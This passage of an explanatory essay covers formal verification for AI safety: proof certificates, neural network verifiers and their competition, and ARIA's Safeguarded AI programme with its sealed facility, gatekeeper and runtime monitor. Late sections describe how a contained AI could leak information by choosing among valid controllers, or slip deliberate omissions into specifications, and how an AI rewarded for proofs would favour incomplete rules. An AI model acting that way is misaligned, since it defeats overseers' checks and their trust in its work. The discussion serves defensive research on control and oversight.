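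The tank rule is a proxy as well. A controller that switches the pump off permanently will satisfy "always (the level is below 10)", but the hospital will have no water. The engineers would add a minimum level, then limits on how long water may stand, so that it doesn't go stale, and on how often the pump may switch on and off. The list for a tank is probably fairly short, because people have long run tanks and know how they fail. Nobody has a comparable list for an assistant that can talk to anyone about any subject.

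Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. The rules for the tank are at level 3, hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. Levels 4 and 5 are specifications that use learned components or that AI helped to write, and comprehensive hand-written rules come only at level 6. At level 4, for example, a robot's rule might be "always stay two metres from any person", with a neural network deciding what counts as a person. Even if the logic around the network is flawless, the proof won't protect someone in a wheelchair if the network classifies them as furniture.

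A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car never touches anything while it is moving" is already close to a formula. This rule doesn't require a general theory of harm, though it misses some dangers, such as stopping on a level crossing.

### A score that proves a limit

Given a specification, a verifier could in principle examine every possible run of the system, but most machines with moving parts have too many possible situations for this to work. A proof certificate avoids the enumeration. It is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and its existence proves that the system meets the specification.

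Control engineers have used certificates for more than a century. To prove that a machine will settle into its resting state, they look for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that keeps falling until the machine gets there. Programmers can prove that a loop will end by finding a whole number that goes down on every pass and can't go below zero. In both cases the proof consists of one function and a few conditions on it, and requires no simulation.

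The version for systems with chance in them is a supermartingale. The designers give every state of the system a score that is never negative. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, and it is at least L in every unsafe state, then

$$P(\text{ever reaching an unsafe state}) \le \frac{\text{starting score}}{L}$$

If a great many runs of the system are each stopped on reaching an unsafe state or after some fixed number of steps, their average final score can't be higher than the starting score. Each run that became unsafe has a final score of at least L, and the others have scores of at least zero. If one run in ten became unsafe, the average would be at least L/10, so the starting score would be too. The argument works for any number of steps, so it also covers the whole future.

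Now suppose that in the world model the tank's level rises by one unit with probability 0.25 at each step and otherwise falls by one. The process stops if the level reaches 0, and the tank overflows at 10. It starts at level 2. Four candidates for the score at level n give very different results:

| Score at level n | Average score one step later | Starting score ÷ L | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
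| n | n − 0.5 | 2/10 = 20% | Valid |
| 2ⁿ | 0.875 × 2ⁿ | 4/1,024 = 0.39% | Valid |
| 3ⁿ | exactly 3ⁿ | 9/59,049 = 1/6,561 | Valid |
| 4ⁿ | 1.19 × 4ⁿ | 16/1,048,576 = 1/65,536 | Rejected, because the score rises |

The score 3ⁿ works because a rise triples it and a fall cuts it to a third, so on average it stays the same (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1). With this score, the chance of an overflow is provably at most 1 in 6,561, slightly above the exact risk of 1 in 7,381. Using 3ⁿ − 1 instead gives the exact risk, since 8/59,048 = 1/7,381. The score 4ⁿ would give a figure almost nine times lower than the true risk, and the check rejects it.

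Finding 3ⁿ took some insight, or some trial and error. Checking it takes nine small sums, one for each level from 1 to 9, and a look at the scores at the start and at level 10. The check is the same whether the score came from an expert, a lucky guess or an untrusted neural network. A bad searcher can waste the verifier's time, but a correct check will reject any false bound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check formal mathematical proofs, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system that found it. MIRI had hoped for an AI whose own thinking people could follow, whereas certificates require them to follow only the check.

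However, the check uses the model's probabilities. If the true chance of a rise is 0.4, the exact risk of an overflow is about 2.2%, roughly 160 times higher. The proof is still valid for the model, so rechecking the sums will not reveal the problem. The operator could notice it only by watching the real tank, where the level would rise much more often than the model predicts.

The remedy from the previous section, using a range of probabilities instead of a single one, also works here. Suppose the modellers claim only that the chance is at most 0.4. The score 1.5ⁿ never rises on average for any probability up to 0.4, even if the probability changes from one step to the next. This proves a bound of 3.9%, which is 256 times as large as 1 in 6,561. If the hospital's limit is 1%, the plan fails, and no other score can change that because the worst-case probability is 2.2%.

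Dalrymple and colleagues give a rough way to account for other errors in the model. If a plan is certain to meet the specification in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan should meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps. At that rate, possible errors in the model matter far more than the difference between 1 in 6,561 and 1 in 7,381.

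### Certificates that a network learns

Nobody can guess a formula like 3ⁿ for an aircraft, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the score. They pick sample states, adjust the weights until the conditions hold there, and then use a solver to search for any state where the conditions fail. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training samples and repeat the process. Abate calls the result a neural proof. The score is learned, and often the controller is too, while the conditions and the solver are understood by people.

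*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, builds the check into training. The method divides the state space into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst violation of the conditions in each cell. It trains the network to reduce the total violation and splits problematic cells into smaller ones. If the total reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the certificate is finished. To prove a 95% chance of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region, the score the network assigns to each state must be at most 1 wherever the system can start, at least 20 wherever it is unsafe, and falling on average everywhere in between.

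Their test case is a standard random process whose number of dimensions, the quantities needed to describe its state, can grow without changing the problem otherwise:

| Quantities in the state | Cells | Time on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The best earlier method for this kind of system ran out of memory at three quantities. For a harder task, Kong and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate together for a simplified model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly forward. The model has three quantities, and the job took almost 23 hours. These are good results for the field, but describing the dam's reservoir, river, rainfall, gates and soil would already use up five quantities.

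Kong and colleagues also tried a method that gives less certainty. They checked a million random states instead of covering the space with cells, and adjusted only the last layer of the network. This handled ten quantities in about 94 seconds. They showed with very high confidence that the conditions fail on at most about 0.013% of the states, as weighted by the sampling distribution. But the failures could be anywhere, and the safety bound holds only if there are none. That risk may be reasonable for random disturbances, but a capable AI looking for weak points might target the states where the conditions fail.

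In reinforcement learning, a system often estimates the value of each state, meaning how much reward it can expect from there. Abate, Contro and colleagues proved that, with the right reward and a controller that satisfies the specification, this value function is a valid certificate once it is flipped so that high values become low. If this works on a large scale, developers could get a candidate certificate with little extra work from training they were already doing. So far the team has tested it on a small grid world, where they could calculate the values exactly instead of learning them.

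### Checking a trained network

When the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to prove something about the network's output for every input in a region. Researchers most often ask about robustness, for instance whether a network that recognises a picture as a stop sign will still do so if every pixel changes by up to 1%. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many altered pictures. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network.

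Verifiers therefore begin with rough bounds. Interval arithmetic passes a range through the network layer by layer, but ignores how the numbers are related. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds the two results. Since x₂ cancels out, the answer is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives the sum and the difference each the range −2 to 2, then adds those ranges to get −4 to 4. The error grows with every layer. A method called CROWN instead bounds each output by a linear formula in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out.

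If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each piece, where the approximations are more accurate. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics chip, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The chip's memory is often the practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's weights over two chips without changing the bounds, and found that the verifier's working data then took up most of the memory.

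The field's annual competition had 3,373 problems in its regular track in 2026, most with a time limit of a few minutes or less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. But the participants vote on which problems go into the regular track, and some of the problems for the largest network concern a change to a single pixel. The networks that act as safety certificates for control systems have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

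In Ladner and colleagues' report, a network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For only 66.0% of the pictures could the verifier prove that the answer would stay correct under a change of less than 1% in every pixel. A similar network classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs for 35.5% against a change of about 3%. Some proofs are missing because the network can be fooled, and others because the verifier ran out of time. On the network with the most unresolved cases, 14% of the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

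*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to speed up the verifier α,β-CROWN on larger networks, image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, and the properties that matter for them don't concern pixels.

The competition includes one language benchmark, based on questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot should answer honestly. A language model turns each question and many rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. A network of about 4,000 parameters then sorts the points into two classes, and the verifier has to prove that every point in a box around the rewordings lands in the right class. A proof covers only the small network and the box, not the language model that produced the points, rewordings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's actual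 answer.

These verifiers are also large programs, unlike the nine sums for the tank, and they can make mistakes. The competition's organisers found that 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is a persistent problem because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Under the rules of earlier years, one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct, if the counterexample was very slightly outside the permitted region. Troxell, Alexandr and Hunt (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed problems with known answers and found several worrying numerical tolerances and a bug in popular tools. The organisers' longer-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program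 can check. Until then, users have to trust the tool that did the search, which a certificate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The falling cost of proof

The clearest measured sign of AI's effect on this work is vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which is based on years of research by a large team. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from vibecheck, but this doesn't prove that its code is correct.

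AI has also become good at writing proofs that a small program can check line by line. Ammann's reading list includes a *Nature* paper from November 2025 on formal mathematics at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar system, in which one model would translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one and another would find the proofs, with each improving the other. They thought such a system could be close to an expert without being dangerous, since it would only add checked facts to a library and would know little about the outside world. Vibecheck came from a general-purpose model, which knows a great deal about the outside world, so people who use such models for proofs have to rely on checking the proofs as their safeguard.

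Software is the obvious place to use proofs once they take less effort to produce. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort of proving code correct rose steeply with program size, so most code has no proof. Ammann's programme is a bet that AI can change this. The need for proofs is also growing, because AI is speeding up the production of unverified code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, work that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that a quarter of the start-ups in one 2025 intake of the investor Y Combinator had code that was 95% AI-generated, and that code developers accept with little or no review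 lacks the kind of evidence safety certification requires.

### Whether the specification is now the bottleneck

Ammann expects that as proofs get easier to produce, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This has largely happened in pure mathematics, where a theorem usually takes a few lines to state, experts can agree on whether those lines are right, and a proof checker verifies the proof.

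The proof is still often the bottleneck for physical systems and picture classifiers. A certificate for five quantities takes 32 hours, and a verifier often can't settle whether a classifier is robust, although anyone can write that specification in one line. AI may help find better algorithms, as vibecheck suggests, but the number of cells will still tend to multiply with each new quantity, however fast the code is written.

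When people are involved, the first problem is the specification, because even effortless proofs won't help if nobody can write down what harm is. Turning a description into mathematics is unreliable even for ordinary tasks. In the test by Djaffal and colleagues, nearly all the games that language models formalised passed the mechanical checks, but most didn't match the reference exactly. A prover could still have derived valid theorems about the mismatched games. The verification competition has had a milder version of this problem. Its standard specification language couldn't express trigonometric functions, so the designers of a power grid benchmark had to build the safety limits into the network itself. This year's new version of the language handles more kinds of property, and the organisers hope it will attract harder ones.

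Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help here by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases that two candidates treat differently. Finding such cases looks the most useful. If one engineer writes "the tank never overflows" and another adds "and never runs dry", a program can produce a run in which the tank stands empty for a week. A nurse could then say which rule the hospital meant without reading any logic. This only works if a person or system has thought of the second rule.

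Letting the same AI write both the specification and the proof calls for caution. In the 2024 plan for mathematics, a formal statement counts as a good translation if the system can prove it and it is as useful as the original for proving other things. Safety rules have no such test of usefulness, and a successful proof can be misleading because a rule that leaves something out is easier to satisfy. An AI rewarded for finished proofs would learn to prefer incomplete rules, such as the one that an empty tank satisfies.

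## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to put guaranteed safe AI into practice as a programme director at ARIA, which lets each director choose the teams to fund. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. He set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design* (Dalrymple, 2024). ARIA has since dropped or changed much of it, mainly because AI improved faster than he had expected.

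### Building a controller inside a sealed facility

Testing could not satisfy Dalrymple, since users will put a system inside loops that its testers never tried. He wanted a limit that holds for every starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I*:

$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe course of events} \mid C) \le p$$

Balancing an electricity grid was one of the uses he had in mind. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide when a region's batteries charge and discharge. Under the 2024 plan, the work would go roughly like this:

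1. Engineers describe the region's lines, batteries and demand in a formal language. AI assistants draft parts of this world model from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, and the engineers correct the drafts.
2. The engineers write the safety specification, for example that the chance of any line overheating in the next 24 hours must stay below 1 in 100,000.
3. A much more capable AI, sealed off from the outside world, produces a small neural network for this one job and searches for a proof that the network meets the specification in the model.
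4. A proof checker tests the proof. If the network fails, the verifier can return an example of the failure, which becomes new training data.
5. The operator installs the small network. The powerful AI never touches the grid.

Dalrymple called the checking side of this workflow a gatekeeper, because the operator installs only what has passed it. ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals described the whole workflow as a "secure production facility" that contains powerful AI and releases only narrower systems with guarantees.

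He also suggested using the verifier during training. If it blocks actions that it would later reject, the network spends no time learning them.

### The monitor and the backup controller

The plan adds a runtime monitor and a backup controller for when events stop fitting the world model. Ammann later described the same safeguard to the critics. The backup performs worse than the main controller but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. On the grid, it might keep the batteries half full and buy expensive power from a neighbouring region until demand returns to the range the model allows.

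The monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a line can safely carry 100 megawatts, its load can rise by at most 2 megawatts a second, and the backup needs 4 seconds to take effect. The load could grow by 8 megawatts in that time, so the monitor must switch to the backup at 92. At 93, the load is still below its limit, but a handover might already be too late. A slower backup forces the monitor to switch earlier, so the operator has to use the worse controller more often.

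Dalrymple considered a variant in which a fast verifier inside the running system checks decisions as they come up. This avoids proving in advance that one network is safe in every possible situation, a computation that can grow exponentially. But the verifier has to finish in time, and the system still needs a safe fallback for when the check fails.

The backup's guarantee also depends on a model, though one that tolerates more error. If demand can rise by 5 megawatts a second, switching at 92 is too late, and the monitor will not flag anything unless its designers made it check for such a rise.

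### Three objections and the money to answer them

Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas, and aimed each at an objection he expected to hear.

| Area in the 2024 plan | Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can specify formally what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications |
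| TA2, Machine Learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has proven limits and outperforms controllers without them |
| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such a system when ordinary AI is available | An organisation that runs one in production |

Much of TA1 is mathematics. Engineers model power lines with differential equations, while epidemiologists and logistics planners often use quite different formalisms. The models need to connect because, for instance, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a vaccine programme changes the epidemic. Dalrymple wanted a common language for all of them, but he didn't want people to build in a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist, as the designers of early AI had tried to do. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton,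 who argues that the world is too complicated for such a list.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of which are still active. Alessandro Abate leads one on certifying AI agents. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, led another that has closed. Together, the 22 projects are meant to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation.

ARIA set aside £14.2 million for the software and user interfaces and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call. Six more teams work on the programme's social side, including one at the University of Warwick that studies how to combine people's differing preferences about safety. In April 2025 ARIA also announced nine application teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first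 AI* (2025).

Dalrymple wanted applications that scientists already agree on how to understand, but that are hard because they have many interacting parts. He also wanted each to offer problems ranging from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, and to have an existing method for comparison. Power dispatch and supply chains fit these criteria well.

### Why a country might accept a gatekeeper

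A working gatekeeper would not stop a rival from building AI without one. Dalrymple planned to address this by changing what governments and companies believed they would give up by restricting AI. He thought they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if doing so would end the acute risk period in less than 15 years, and if those systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

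An appendix to the 2024 plan turns this into a game between two players, who each choose the guaranteed path or the unrestricted one. On the guaranteed path, a player earns only a fraction α₀ of the unrestricted value for *T* years, and the full value afterwards. The model discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time, so γ = 1/1.0533. The share of the total value that a player keeps is then

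$$\alpha = \gamma^{T} + (1-\gamma^{T})\,\alpha_0$$

| Case in Dalrymple's model | Years (*T*) | Value meanwhile (α₀) | Share kept (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believe now | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

Years matter more than early profits here, since most of the value comes after the restrictions end.

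The model assigns a value of 0 to a catastrophe and 1 to winning the race with an aligned AI. Dalrymple's least confident estimate puts the chance of catastrophe from unrestricted AI at 50%. A player who races against a cautious opponent will almost certainly win, so the expected payoff is about 0.5. This is more than 0.23, so under current beliefs both players race. But a player who trusts the other to be careful will be careful too, because 0.5 is less than 0.54 or 0.66. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

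The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of catastrophe. A government that puts the chance at 10% expects 0.9 from racing, and no plausible result from ARIA would outweigh that. Even in the most favourable case in the table, racing is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance below about a third (ignoring the small risk that a guaranteed system fails). Similarly, in Dalrymple's own sensitivity analysis, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of accident is low, so each player gains by racing whatever the other does. Evidence that gatekeepers work and make money could therefore persuade governments that already consider unrestricted AI very dangerous, but it would do little to persuade the others.

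### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

TA2 was to supply the machine learning for the programme. ARIA split it into two phases and set out the terms in its April 2025 call for proposals. In Phase 1, up to five teams of one or two people would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. In Phase 2, one organisation would receive £18 million to do the research in 2026 and 2027.

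The conditions for Phase 2 were unusually strict because the research could be misused. A method that makes AI reliably satisfy any specification will also work for a criminal's specification, and Dalrymple had warned in 2024 that success would make misuse substantially easier. The host had to be a UK non-profit with excellent security, and had to bring at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the research and up to 40 on the organisation, including who would sit on its board and how it would stop anyone from changing its mission later.

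ARIA funded a handful of teams in Phase 1, including Conjecture's cognitive emulation project. Because Conjecture is a company, it would have had to create or join a separate non-profit to host Phase 2. The Phase 1 grants paid for plans, and ARIA did not ask the teams for prototypes or experiments, so Phase 1 provides no evidence on whether cognitive emulation or any other approach would have worked.

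Applications for Phase 2 were due on October 1, 2025, and ARIA had kept the right to choose nobody. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on November 28, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would soon arrive by default. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

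The reasoning is sound for the parts of TA2 that general models were bound to improve at, such as searching for proofs and turning descriptions into formal models. It is weaker for the part meant to answer the economic objection. Better general models alone don't show that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one on a power grid. Somebody has to build both and compare them, and cancelling the award left nobody with that as their main job.

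ARIA then dropped the planned second round of TA3, which would have funded applications in energy, transport and similar fields. The original idea was to offer industry a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to the programme's web page, ARIA dropped the round because it now considers that assumption false. It allowed the existing application projects to finish and considered extending a few of them.

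### A toolkit for AI agents

Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director. According to her May 2026 thesis, AI had progressed faster than the 2024 plan assumed, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore moved the programme's effort towards making society harder to harm, whether or not anyone agrees to restrict AI.

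The £18 million went to the toolkit, which is now the core of the programme. Ammann expects its main users to be large groups of AI agents, with a small number of people directing them. Existing proof software suits a person working through one file at a time, so the toolkit's designers want to change several things:

- Agents would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that they can look up and change one part without rereading a long text.
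- The database would accept a new fact only with a valid proof, and would check only what the change affects.
- Each agent would work on its own copy, and failed attempts would stay on record.
- When two agents' changes conflict, the system would identify the rule that the combination breaks.

She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which later became the basis for an industry of database software.

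Ammann also treats trust between organisations as a problem to solve. If a company gives a regulator a proof about its grid controller, the regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the installed controller, which the company may not want to reveal. A team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany is working on ways to verify safety without exposing private information. Even without an international agreement, regulators or insurers could ask for such proofs one industry at a time, though the thesis reports no case of this yet.

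The 2024 arrangement remains one possible use. Ammann still describes systems made of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, and wants designers to certify the three together.

The programme puts cybersecurity first, partly because it can get results sooner there than in physical infrastructure. In November 2025, Dalrymple gave the example of a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. AI has also made the work more urgent. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious.

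Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, but defenders also have to install each fix on old systems that must keep running. In a call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann argues that proof removes this disadvantage. If a program provably stays within its specification, an attacker who can only send it data has nothing to exploit. The claim excludes phishing, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. By the call's estimate, only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proofs could stop.

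### HACMS and the results so far

Ammann's main evidence is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its verified helicopter software withstood expert attackers, known as red teams. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Proving software correct took too much labour for the method to spread. The proof for the seL4 operating-system core took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and in practice more.

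As evidence that AI can reduce this work, Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark that gave general-purpose models 12,504 specifications and asked them to write code that meets each one, with a proof that it does. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, on 44% in Verus, which works with Rust, and on 27% in Lean, where proofs have to be more explicit. Newer models are much better at proofs. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and writing them is a large part of the work on a real system.

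Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how developers of Lean used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The result is impressive, but the guarantee depends on which theorem is proved, and this one covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker can send a damaged file that never went through the compressor, and handling it safely needs a separate proof or protection.

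Like HACMS, the cybersecurity projects rely on red teams, but they work much faster, in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week attacking it, and everyone then spends a week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA estimated that computing alone would cost up to £200,000 per team per cycle. It planned to fund three to six building teams and one red team with £20 million, but eventually backed eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

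The call set a start date of September 1, 2026, so a team that started on time would have finished its first cycle around the end of October. ARIA has not published any results from the proofs or the attacks, and it is still accepting applications for more teams.

The older projects have produced mostly groundwork. The clearest example on ARIA's page is a team from the start-up HASH that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and picked out the most promising uses. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. ARIA reports no certified controller in operation and gives no figure for money saved or drugs delivered on time.

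After two and a half years, Safeguarded AI has no equivalent of the HACMS helicopter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2024 plan was harder. It aimed to verify learned controllers in uncertain physical surroundings, whereas HACMS verified programs that people had written. Since the change of direction, though, Safeguarded AI has had much the same aim as HACMS. A fair test for ARIA's teams will be whether they can use a small fraction of the 27 person-years to build components that survive expert attack.

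### Whether the plan needs the danger it guards against

The plan can look circular. ARIA needs very capable AI to model a power grid in detail, train a controller for it and prove that the controller is safe. An AI that can do all that may already be able to cause the harm that the guarantee is supposed to prevent. Dickson raises a version of this objection when he doubts that AI would help with modelling before it became too dangerous. ARIA's workflow diagram gives the objection some support, since it shows the AI that produces the controllers and proofs in red, with a note that it is "unsafe to deploy directly".

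Ammann replies that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small program can check any proof. ARIA's 2025 design therefore uses the dangerous AI only for controllers and proofs, which a machine can check. AI at or below human level helps people write the world model and specification, which people then have to read and approve.

The dangerous AI could still influence the world through its output. If 1,024 different controllers meet the specification, the AI can send 10 bits of information out of the sealed facility by choosing one of them, perhaps to a copy of itself that knows the code. It can do so again with every new task. To prevent this, ARIA's design calls for a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. If only one answer can pass, the AI can convey only whether it answered. Uniqueness is hard to achieve because a problem can have many good solutions. Thousands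 of good schedules exist for a set of batteries, so the engineers would need a rule that selects exactly one of them and a proof that no other schedule satisfies it.

The reply holds up well for proofs if the checking program is correct. Ammann lists proof checkers among the targets she would like teams to verify, since a flaw in one would undermine everything it had approved. The reply holds up less well for the rest of the work. An agent might prove that a firewall forwards messages only from addresses on an approved list, but leave out any rule about who may change the list. The checker would accept the proof, and an attacker who can edit the list would get in. The proof would look the same whether the agent left out the rule by accident or on purpose.

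People therefore have to catch such gaps while agents produce models and specifications far faster than anyone can read them. Ammann wants software that points reviewers to odd cases, hidden assumptions and the decisions that most need a human, so that a small team can supervise a much larger group of agents. That software will probably rely on AI too.

She acknowledges the limit in her thesis's list of unsettled questions, where she writes that how much AI can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are" and asks whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do, the agents will mostly try to write honest specifications, and reviewers will be looking for mistakes. If they don't, the proofs will still be valid, but reviewers will be looking for omissions that a capable system chose because people were unlikely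 to notice them.

The 2025 changes also weakened the plan's original protection, because the award that ARIA cancelled included the sealed facility, with its strict board and security rules. The cybersecurity teams can use any AI they can get, including models on the open market, which attackers can buy too. The circularity therefore matters less than it did in 2024, when ARIA might itself have created a dangerous AI to get its proofs. Companies have built such systems anyway. The cybersecurity projects now have to harden important software before attackers get to it, using agents that they can only partly check and must otherwise trust.

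## Turning learned algorithms into code that can be checked

It is much easier to prove things about ordinary programs, as ARIA's cybersecurity teams are trying to do, than about neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, therefore proposed using neural networks to learn a task but not to carry it out. After training, another AI would work out the algorithm in the network's weights and rewrite it as ordinary code. AI would also search for a proof that the code meets a specification, and a small program would check the proof. The operator would then run the code and discard the network.

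### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks learn well because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the score, so gradient descent can work out which way to adjust every weight. By contrast, changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and it is hard to tell from the failure what to try next. Networks lose this advantage after training, when the weights no longer need adjusting. The "black box helps for learning, not for execution", they write, and they expected ordinary code that does the same job to run just as efficiently.

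Tegmark and Omohundro's plan involved four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms for tasks such as translation. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help, and hoped that AI would soon do the coding and proving.

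Tegmark and Omohundro saw two ways for AI to produce the code. A language model could write down what it had learned, as a physicist who can catch a ball can also write the equations for how it falls. But humans are the only species that does this well, so they worried that an AI able to turn all its own know-how into code would already be an AGI, and that by then it might be too late. The alternative was to give a different AI full access to the trained network and have it work out what the weights do, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability.

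The plan assumes that a network's ability comes from an algorithm that someone can write down at a reasonable length. This is sometimes true for very small networks.

### Thirty-two small programs

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for some simple tasks. They used recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory of what they have read. Each of their 62 tasks was to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into another list. The tasks include keeping a running total, noticing when two numbers in a row are equal, and tracking a falling object. They left out any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

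Their software, MIPS, works in four steps. For adding two binary numbers, they go like this:

1. MIPS trains many networks and looks for the smallest one that gets every test answer right. For binary addition, a memory of two numbers is enough.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights behave identically, because one layer can stretch or rotate the memory and the next can undo it. MIPS looks for a plain version and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
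3. It records the memory thousands of times while the network works. For binary addition, the recorded points fall into four tight clusters, so the memory is really storing two bits, each 0 or 1.
4. It makes a table of which cluster follows which, and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

The core of the resulting program is two lines of Python:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
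```

Here `c` and `d` are the digits in the current column, `b` is the carry from the previous column and `a` is the digit of the answer. The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. The program starts at the right, carries once, out of the sixth column, and gets 1011111, which is 95. So the network had learned, from examples alone, the method that children are taught at school. Claude adds the same two numbers in a different way, even though its training data included many explanations of carrying.

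When the memory stores whole numbers instead of bits, MIPS checks whether the gaps between recorded values are all multiples of one number. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values probably stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

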